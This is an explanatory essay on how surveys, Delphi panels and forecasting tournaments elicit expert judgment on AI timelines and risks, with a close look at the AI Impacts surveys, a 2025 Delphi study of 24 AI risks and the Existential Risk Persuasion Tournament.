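# Delphi panels, forecasting tournaments and surveys as ways of eliciting expert judgment on AI

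## How to judge an elicitation method, and what one-off surveys deliver

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from knowledgeable people by a set procedure, usually as probabilities or dates. Planners for advanced AI rely on it because there is no data on the events they care about most, such as the arrival of machines that can do every job. A planner who wants the year by which AI has an even chance of replacing surgeons must decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can change the result by years, and some by decades.

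*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that interviews and surveys are the most common ways of eliciting expert judgment, and lists the main alternatives. In a one-off survey, people fill in a questionnaire once and never see anyone else's answers. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own. In a forecasting tournament, participants compete and the organisers score their forecasts against outcomes or some other set standard. A standing panel is a fixed group that answers questions repeatedly over months or years. One example is LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, are an alternative to all of these methods.

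### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same answer when someone repeats it, rewords the question or asks a similar group. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened. Accuracy matters more, but researchers can measure it only on resolved questions, those whose outcome is known, and most forecasts about mid-century won't resolve for a long time. They can test reliability now. Low reliability also limits accuracy, because if two wordings of one question yield dates seventy years apart, at least one of the dates is badly wrong. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a group that gives the same answer every year may be repeating a mistake.

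The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain surgical exam by December, and Ben gives 60%. If the system passes, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16. If it fails, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.36, because she was more confident that it would pass. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

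The rule also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². That simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest, and therefore best, when q = p. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five, so scorers average over many questions. They must first convert forecasts of dates into yes-or-no questions such as "Will it happen by 2030?"

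### Early evidence

Before large surveys, the main evidence on AI forecasts was public statements. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. This suggested that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when AI would arrive.

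The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not who was an expert. One of the eight options was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who deferred to experts. That label appeared on 62 entries and was missing from 33, exactly the sizes of the supposed expert and non-expert groups. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

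Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession, though the data were limited. Among researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the attempt to build a machine with broad human-level ability), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, 13% and 50%. AGI researchers thus tended to expect AGI sooner than the other groups. This could reflect knowledge or self-selection, and we can't tell which from a collection of volunteered statements. The clustering is weaker but still present across all the predictions, 36% of which fall 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, adds that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, which weakly suggests that evidence wasn't changing people's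 predictions much.

A survey at least asks everyone the same question. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey's weak point was its sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and that the AGI specialists were the most eager to respond. The median of such a mixed sample depends on how many people from each group reply.

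### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts defined its survey population in advance. For the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than Müller and Bostrom, who had defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate set of respondents were asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

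*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two waves and compares all three. Each year below is when the combined forecast reaches the stated probability.

| Wave | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All NIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
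| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth wave took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, described its results as "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 wave as the latest large expert survey. The 2047 estimate therefore reflects opinion from October 2023, which is old by the standards of this field.

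HLMI forecasts differed little between neighbouring fields but far more by region. Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to other specialists and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, compared with 2057 from machine learning researchers in the 2016 wave. In that wave, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. The regional gap has appeared in every wave since, though by 2023 Asian respondents expected HLMI only about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

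Some of the milestones from 2016 can now be checked. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of them, and the median forecasts were 2024 for simple Python code such as a sorting routine and 2026 for a good high-school history essay. Language models did both earlier. The forecasts for mathematics were much further off. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, around 2050, and to produce theorems fit for top journals around 2059. In 2026 AI systems are proving results that professional mathematicians had left open for decades. The journal milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, so it is arguable whether AI has fully met it, but the Putnam forecast was more than twenty years too late. Respondents in 2023 didn't foresee this progress either, and expected publishable theorems about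 20 years after a bestselling novel.

Some errors went the other way. The median forecast in 2016 was that robots would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but the researchers who answered in 2023 still placed this in the future. A few hits and misses can't replace a score over all 32 milestones, but they suggest that the respondents misjudged which abilities would come first. An overall adjustment for optimism or pessimism would not fix that.

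Surveys can do better on shorter horizons. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an online survey about AI in 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. The respondents' median date for HLMI was 2030, but they were a different group of people, and the definition covered only cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the 2025 questions, so a year of resolved questions gave almost no help in deciding whose long-range date to believe.

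### What wording does to the answer

In the 2023 wave, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after. But its forecast date was 69 years later, and the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three waves.

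The gap between the dates given for HLMI and for full automation may come from the questionnaire rather than from a real difference between the two events. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but respondents had read an instruction on both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question came with an assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the full-automation question had also just estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

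A second wording effect is cleaner because both versions of the question ask about the same event. A random half of the respondents gave a year for a fixed probability ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave a probability for a fixed year ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) tabulates the raw answers from 2023. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. The second gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI within 20 years, and reached 50% only at 40 years. With curves fitted to the answers, the times to a 50% chance are 17 and 34 years. Both earlier waves show an effect in the same direction.

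This is a failure of reliability in the strict sense. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so different opinions can't explain the difference, and both versions ask for points on the same curve. A respondent with a settled view would give matching answers to both. Many respondents probably have no settled view and form one on the spot from whatever is in the question. AI Impacts keeps every version in each wave and averages over the two forms, which gives a steadier number, but there is no evidence on which form is closer to the truth.

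Estimates of the probability of disaster may depend even more on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the graduates saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and replied in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that respondents to its own survey, whose median was 5% for extinction or a similar catastrophe, meant such tiny numbers. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the median. This argument is reasonable, but a direct test on AI researchers would be better.

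### Combining the answers

The analysts calculated the 2047 date from all the responses. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves' probabilities at every year. Averaging the years directly would not give a useful date, because a few people answer "never". Adamczewski finds that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

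When probabilities are averaged, it makes little difference whether a forecast is 1% or 0.1%. Averaged with a forecast of 10%, they give 5.5% and 5.05%. A sceptical minority can also keep the average low for centuries, so the averaged probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has little confidence that it is the better choice, and he pools the task and occupation questions with equal weight. His combined forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The curve-fitting hardly affects the total, even though some individual fits are terrible.

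His more useful point is that reports of the survey leave out much of what it found. The narrow band around the published curves shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the researchers disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60%, but readers rarely learn this. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either headline date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date. A policymaker who reads "2047" in a briefing is probably seeing only one of the two dates, without the spread.

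### Criticisms and checks

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey didn't take it, and those who did may hold unusual views. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this risk by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation ("the future of AI progress"), sending repeated reminders and offering $50, a payment that had markedly raised the response rate in a pilot. They then looked up several hundred people who had not replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Most of these traits had little connection with forecasts.

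Such a comparison can't show whether respondents' opinions differ from those of non-respondents, but AI Impacts has a decent indirect check. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, gave the same 5% median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole group. The figure is therefore unlikely to be the result of worried people being more willing to respond. This check covers the risk questions and is less help with the predicted dates.

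Respondents to one-off surveys also tend to answer quickly. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey spent about 16 minutes on it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP members spend a median of 44 minutes on each round and write out their reasons. AI Impacts keeps its survey short to attract people with no special interest in the subject, and divides the questions among random subsets of respondents so that nobody has to answer all of them. It also tests the wording on researchers who think aloud as they answer. Even so, the analysts had to discard answers from 206 people in 2023 who gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They were about one in thirteen of those who answered such questions, even though the group surveyed has more mathematical training than most.

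Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are not necessarily skilled forecasters. The respondents were chosen for their knowledge of AI, not for a record of accurate forecasts, which is how tournament organisers select so-called superforecasters. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the results as a reliable guide to the truth and recommend combining them with trend extrapolation, economic models and other sources. They defend the survey by arguing that the average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than the individual guesses. Averaging helps when errors are independent and cancel out, but it does not correct an error that everyone shares, as the mathematics milestones show.

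One-off surveys, by design, don't let respondents exchange reasons, and no check makes up for this. A respondent who has overlooked an important fact won't learn it from one who hasn't. Some respondents get open-ended questions, but their replies go to the analysts, not to other respondents. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Given the spread of actual answers, many of them must have been mistaken.

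### What surveys do well

Despite this, a survey is the only one of these methods that can show what a whole profession thinks. Before the AI Impacts waves, people could claim that nobody who worked in AI took the extinction risk seriously. Thousands of answers with a median of 5% refuted that claim, whether or not 5% is a good forecast. AI Impacts puts its payments to respondents at around $100,000, a modest price.

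The other strength of surveys is that they can be repeated, which partly makes up for their sensitivity to wording. If a question's wording makes everyone's answer 20 years too late in every wave, the dates are wrong but the change between waves is still informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier with the wording unchanged. The addition of four new venues doesn't explain the shift, since respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the full sample. The shift also appears across question forms, since even the form that tends to produce later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

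Over a longer span, the forecasts moved in different directions. Grace and colleagues compared the predicted dates for 18 individual tasks with those from the 2016 wave and found that 15 had moved later, while the date for doing every task at once had moved 14 years earlier.

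## Running a Delphi panel, and Gruetzemacher's case for it

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets experts hear one another's reasons anonymously, without meeting. In a meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks most, and anonymity removes much of that pressure.

### The procedure

The organiser first works out what kinds of knowledge the question needs and recruits people with each kind. After the first questionnaire, the organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the spread of answers and the reasons given, and the experts answer again. The organiser should choose a stopping rule before the first round, such as ending after a fixed number of rounds or once answers stop changing. Otherwise the organiser may be tempted to continue until the panel agrees and then report the agreement as a finding.

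Suppose an organiser asks five experts how likely it is that a robot will remove a patient's appendix without human help by the end of 2030. The answers in this invented example are:

| Expert | Round 1 | Reason given | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 5% | No agency will approve such a robot by then | 25% |
| Hospital lawyer | 10% | Hospitals will fear lawsuits | 20% |
| Surgeon | 20% | Robots can already do some of the steps | 30% |
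| Roboticist | 40% | Robots have done similar operations on pigs | 40% |
| Trial designer | 60% | A trial on patients will start in 2028 | 50% |

The median rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 55 points to 30. The panellists may have learned from each other. The regulator was thinking of approval for general use, but a single operation in a trial would count, and the regulator hadn't heard about the trial. They may also have conformed, if the regulator and the trial designer saw that their answers were the two extremes and felt uncomfortable. The numbers fit both explanations, so it helps to ask people why they moved, since someone who has learned something can usually say what it was. The rise in the median is weaker evidence of learning, though the median would hardly change if people were only drifting towards the middle.

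Dropouts can also narrow the spread. If the regulator and the trial designer had left after round 1, the remaining answers would have run from 10% to 40%, the same 30-point gap, without anyone changing their mind. Organisers should therefore measure movement only among people who answered both rounds.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, closely resembles Delphi. Experts make a private estimate, discuss their reasons, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. Nobody asks the experts to agree, so they face less pressure to conform.

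### Gruetzemacher's argument

Ross Gruetzemacher, a forecasting researcher then at Auburn University, began with a survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). The researchers asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about five scenarios of transformative AI, meaning AI that could reshape society. They also asked calibration questions, which test whether people are right as often as their stated confidence implies. A substantial share of the experts' forecasts were poorly calibrated.

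Later that year, in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) argued that dates alone make poor forecasts. Nobody knows how to build human-level AI or exactly what would count as it, and AI might transform society without reaching that level. A planner can't learn from a single date which technologies will come first or what they depend on. Statistical methods can't provide this information either, because there isn't enough past data.

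He thought Delphi suited such uncertain questions better than the alternatives. He believed that prediction markets work best on short-term, straightforward questions, and that superforecasters do no better than chance on events more than five years away. He also cited Beard and colleagues' evaluation of ways to estimate risks to humanity's survival, which rated Delphi among the most promising methods and found neither markets nor superforecasting especially suitable.

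Gruetzemacher proposed combining expert judgment with scenario mapping. A scenario map is a network in which each point is a possible technology or development and each arrow shows that one helps bring about another. The idea was partly a response to a failed workshop in 2009. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes how 13 specialists met there to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI, but tended to favour routes that matched their own research and ended up with a set of milestones instead. A scenario map can hold all the competing routes, so the experts don't have to settle on one. Traditional scenario exercises describe two to eight futures, while one mapping technique typically handles 30 to 50.

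Gruetzemacher called his own version judgmental distillation mapping. It works like this:

1. The forecasting team collects trend data, existing forecasts, and scenarios from interviews or workshops.
2. The team divides this material among experts, who comment on it in questionnaires and interviews. An expert who sees a trend line, for example, says whether it can continue and why.
3. From the answers, the team draws a map of roughly six to 20 technologies, with arrows weighted by how strongly one affects another.
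4. The team gets a probability distribution over dates for each technology at the start of the map. It can use a Delphi panel, a prediction market or superforecasters for this.
5. A computer picks a date for each of these technologies at random from its distribution, works out when the later ones would follow, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The result is a distribution of dates for every later technology.
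6. The team uses the map to plan and to choose questions for the next round, perhaps a year later.

Suppose the simulation covers a household robot that needs both a better hand, equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, and a better planning system, equally likely in 2029 or 2035. The robot arrives two years after the later of the two. If the two dates are independent, the robot has a 25% chance of arriving in 2031, 25% in 2034 and 50% in 2037. If an investment boom would bring both parts early and its absence would make both late, the chances are 50% for 2031 and 50% for 2037. The experts' dates for the parts are the same in both cases, but the chance of a robot by 2031 doubles. A team that overlooks a common cause can therefore get the wrong answer even if it draws the arrows carefully.

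Delphi is an optional input to Gruetzemacher's method, alongside markets and superforecasting, which is a smaller role than his reputation as a Delphi advocate might suggest. He says that none of the three can directly forecast the technologies further along the map, and he doesn't recommend asking a Delphi panel for the year of human-level AI. He also admits that his method is expensive and leaves a lot to the judgment of the team running it. The paper's sample map uses made-up inputs.

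In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) demonstrated two new mapping methods and tried out Delphi as a way to find good questions for prediction markets and tournaments. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, combined "Delphi-inspired" expert groups with scenario tools to describe possible futures for advanced AI, and said that its approach might not work for other studies. Sarma and colleagues see scenarios as a complement to numerical forecasts, especially for thinking about sudden breaks from past trends.

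### Evidence on accuracy

Gruetzemacher himself pointed out the largest gap in the argument. When he wrote, he knew of no study that had assessed how good technology forecasts were when made with Delphi or any of the other leading judgment methods.

In a 1999 review of published experiments on subjects other than AI, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted how often Delphi panels were more accurate than other groups. Against the simple average of estimates from people who had no contact with one another, Delphi won 12 comparisons, lost two and tied two. Against ordinary open discussion, it won five, lost one and tied two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured ways of running a group.

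This is a good record, but a count of wins doesn't measure how large the improvements were. Many of the experiments used students, most of whom had no special knowledge of the questions. Gruetzemacher notes that college football was one of the few subjects on which they might count as experts. Delphi works by spreading knowledge that only some members have, so these experiments may understate what it can do with experts. They may also miss problems that arise with experts, such as attachment to a position they have defended in public.

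Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and Andreas Graefe compared Delphi with prediction markets in 2007. They found that markets had some advantages where they were feasible, but that Delphi could handle a broader range of problems, including very uncertain ones, and was underused. Unlike a market, a Delphi panel doesn't need an outcome that will settle bets, so it has the fewest alternatives on questions where nobody can check its answers for a long time.

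### The 2020 panel on research priorities

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi panel to ask experts which questions about forecasting AI progress deserved study and which methods researchers should use, rather than to produce forecasts. They invited 32 people, of whom 15 took part and 12 went on to rate the resulting lists from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Experts could skip items, so only six to eight rated the importance of each method below.

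| Method | Mean importance (raters) | Mean feasibility (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of statistical and judgment methods | 4.52 (6) | 3.78 (5) |
| Delphi | 3.69 (7) | 4.29 (7) |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 (8) | 3.71 (7) |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 (8) | 3.93 (7) |

The ranking is weak evidence for Delphi. Its half-point lead over prediction markets is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about two-thirds of a point), so it could easily be due to chance. The result is a little surprising, though, because five of the 15 participants helped develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets and might have been expected to favour them.

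The panel also lacked most of what distinguishes a Delphi from a survey. The organisers summarised the first-round answers and invited anonymous comments, but received only two minor ones. The experts then gave their ratings once, with no chance to revise them after seeing the group's. The organisers also accidentally omitted one of the main questions, on what forecasters should try to predict, from the rating form.

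The experts rated the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress above all the others. They also thought it important and feasible to find out how well existing methods, including Delphi and prediction markets, work for forecasting technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a simple test in which a Delphi panel of PhD students in AI would answer the same questions as the forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They suggested students because there are few experts, and badly run studies could discourage those experts from taking part in future. The complaint about earlier experiments on students could also be made about this test, although doctoral students in AI at least know the subject.

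### The 272-expert panel on AI risks

A much larger panel did produce probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and could read the comments.

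On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The estimates for five risks stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. A loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. The financial threshold was $10 billion until people testing the questionnaire pointed out that some risks already do more damage than that. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between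 0.01% and 0.35%. These don't contradict the figures here, because the XPT defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the 18 results as separate chances of disaster, since the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Self-selection is another problem. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Experts then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. On average they claimed expertise in about eight of the 24, which is a loose standard of expertise. Only 34 people claimed it for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. People often study a danger because they think it is serious, and Saeri and colleagues accept that this may have raised the estimates. But the bias doesn't always seem to raise them. When all the experts picked their top three concerns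 from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, but the severity ratings from those who claimed expertise in it had placed it only twentieth.

The paper gives no figures for how much answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether three rounds produced a different result from asking the same people once. The questionnaire may have discouraged changes, since it filled in each expert's earlier answers and keeping them took no effort. The study's data are public, and an analysis of which experts changed their answers, and in which direction, would help anyone planning a panel.

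Some disagreements remained after all three rounds, and Saeri and colleagues say that "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves" them. Experts disagreed about who should be responsible for a risk partly because they held different values, and more facts wouldn't settle that. They also disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, for which there is often no past record to learn from. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, as a possible next step.

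The written reasons were useful even where the panel didn't converge. Experts rated harm to AI systems themselves as low in severity, but their comments showed that many were unsure how to apply a scale written for harm to humans. A survey that collected only ratings would have made the experts seem unconcerned. Because of this uncertainty, the authors left these ratings out of their main charts.

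### The cost in expert time

Taking part in a Delphi panel is a lot of work for busy people. For each risk, the 2026 questionnaire called for two probability distributions and up to 28 ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. An expert who rated eight risks in full would have given more than 200 ratings in the first round, followed by two more rounds of reading and revision. Saeri and colleagues decided against dividing the risks more finely because of the extra work for the experts. Co-authorship is one way to reward experts without paying them, and many panel members became co-authors of the paper, which lists 188 names.

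Because of these costs, some researchers are trying to replace part of the panel with language models. In December 2025 Barrett, Murray and colleagues published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which used both a Delphi panel of human experts and language models simulating experts. Simulated experts are cheap and don't get tired, so a team can ask them far more questions. But copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 20 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people. They also can't supply what human experts have learned at work and never written down. Before relying on a simulated panel, a team should at least ask human experts a sample of the questions and compare the answers.

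## Running a tournament or standing panel, and whether argument changes minds

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks did not establish how much its 272 experts influenced one another. The Forecasting Research Institute had tried to measure such influence three years earlier in the XPT, its tournament on existential risks, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute put experts and superforecasters on the same teams and offered them money for accurate forecasts and for good arguments.

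### How the XPT worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, whose track records came from questions that resolved within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Some summaries swap the two numbers. For example, Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute gives 80 superforecasters in the text, but its table shows 88 of them answering the AI questions.

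Ezra Karger, one of the institute's research directors, described the procedure in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They compared reasons and revised their forecasts.
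3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members revised a last time.

Every participant answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words.

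The organisers set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. The long-range questions, which run as far as 2100, resolve too late for such rewards, so the organisers paid people for predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). They also gave cash prizes for persuasive reasoning to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. However, the long-range estimates that the institute mostly reports are participants' own beliefs, which they gave separately and without payment for accuracy.

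### What the two groups forecast

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the final median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| Event | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
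| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%, which suggests that experts don't simply give higher numbers for any rare event. The groups also disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and experts expected one by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

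The gap matters to people who use the forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) treated the XPT as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and his results differed greatly depending on which group's numbers he used. The gap may matter less for some decisions. When Hadshar and the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

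### How far each side moved

At the start, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank by slightly more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, while the ratio fell by about a third, from 12 to 8. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm a disaster would do, and the gap in points is more useful to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

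I would be wrong to credit all of this to persuasion.

The superforecasters lowered their forecasts, moving away from the experts, although learning from the experts should have led them to raise their forecasts. The experts may have learned from the superforecasters, but Karger also suggests that news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured them. The narrowing is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent of one another, which is doubtful because the participants had spent months arguing in teams.

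Drop-out makes the change even harder to interpret. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had left. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He worries less about the final estimates, because he thinks the people who left would not have changed their views much. But, as in a Delphi panel, the group's result can shift just because people leave.

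Hadshar's figures show how large this effect can be. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered a follow-up survey. The median of their existing forecasts for extinction from AI was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. For the 21 of 29 AI experts who answered, the median was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. These differences come entirely from who answered.

In the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

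### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the question. He also said he never got to know his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Other participants wanted video calls. But the institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants, so weak engagement can't fully explain the result.

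Participants also had reasons to discount the other side's expertise. The superforecasters had no track record on questions about 2100, and many experts had chosen their field because they thought the danger was serious. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger describes an expert who relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. These are anecdotes, but distrust of each other's judgment would explain why people could read each other's reasons for months without changing their forecasts.

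Different starting assumptions probably mattered too. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, which suggests a general view about how fragile the world is. The risks may also be connected, so this pattern need not be a bias. For example, AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

The follow-up survey gives a rough test of whether the two groups disagreed only about when advanced AI would arrive. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1%, and the experts' rose to 6%. If the groups disagreed only about timing, their estimates should have converged. The ratio between the medians fell from about nine to six, but the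 gap in percentage points grew.

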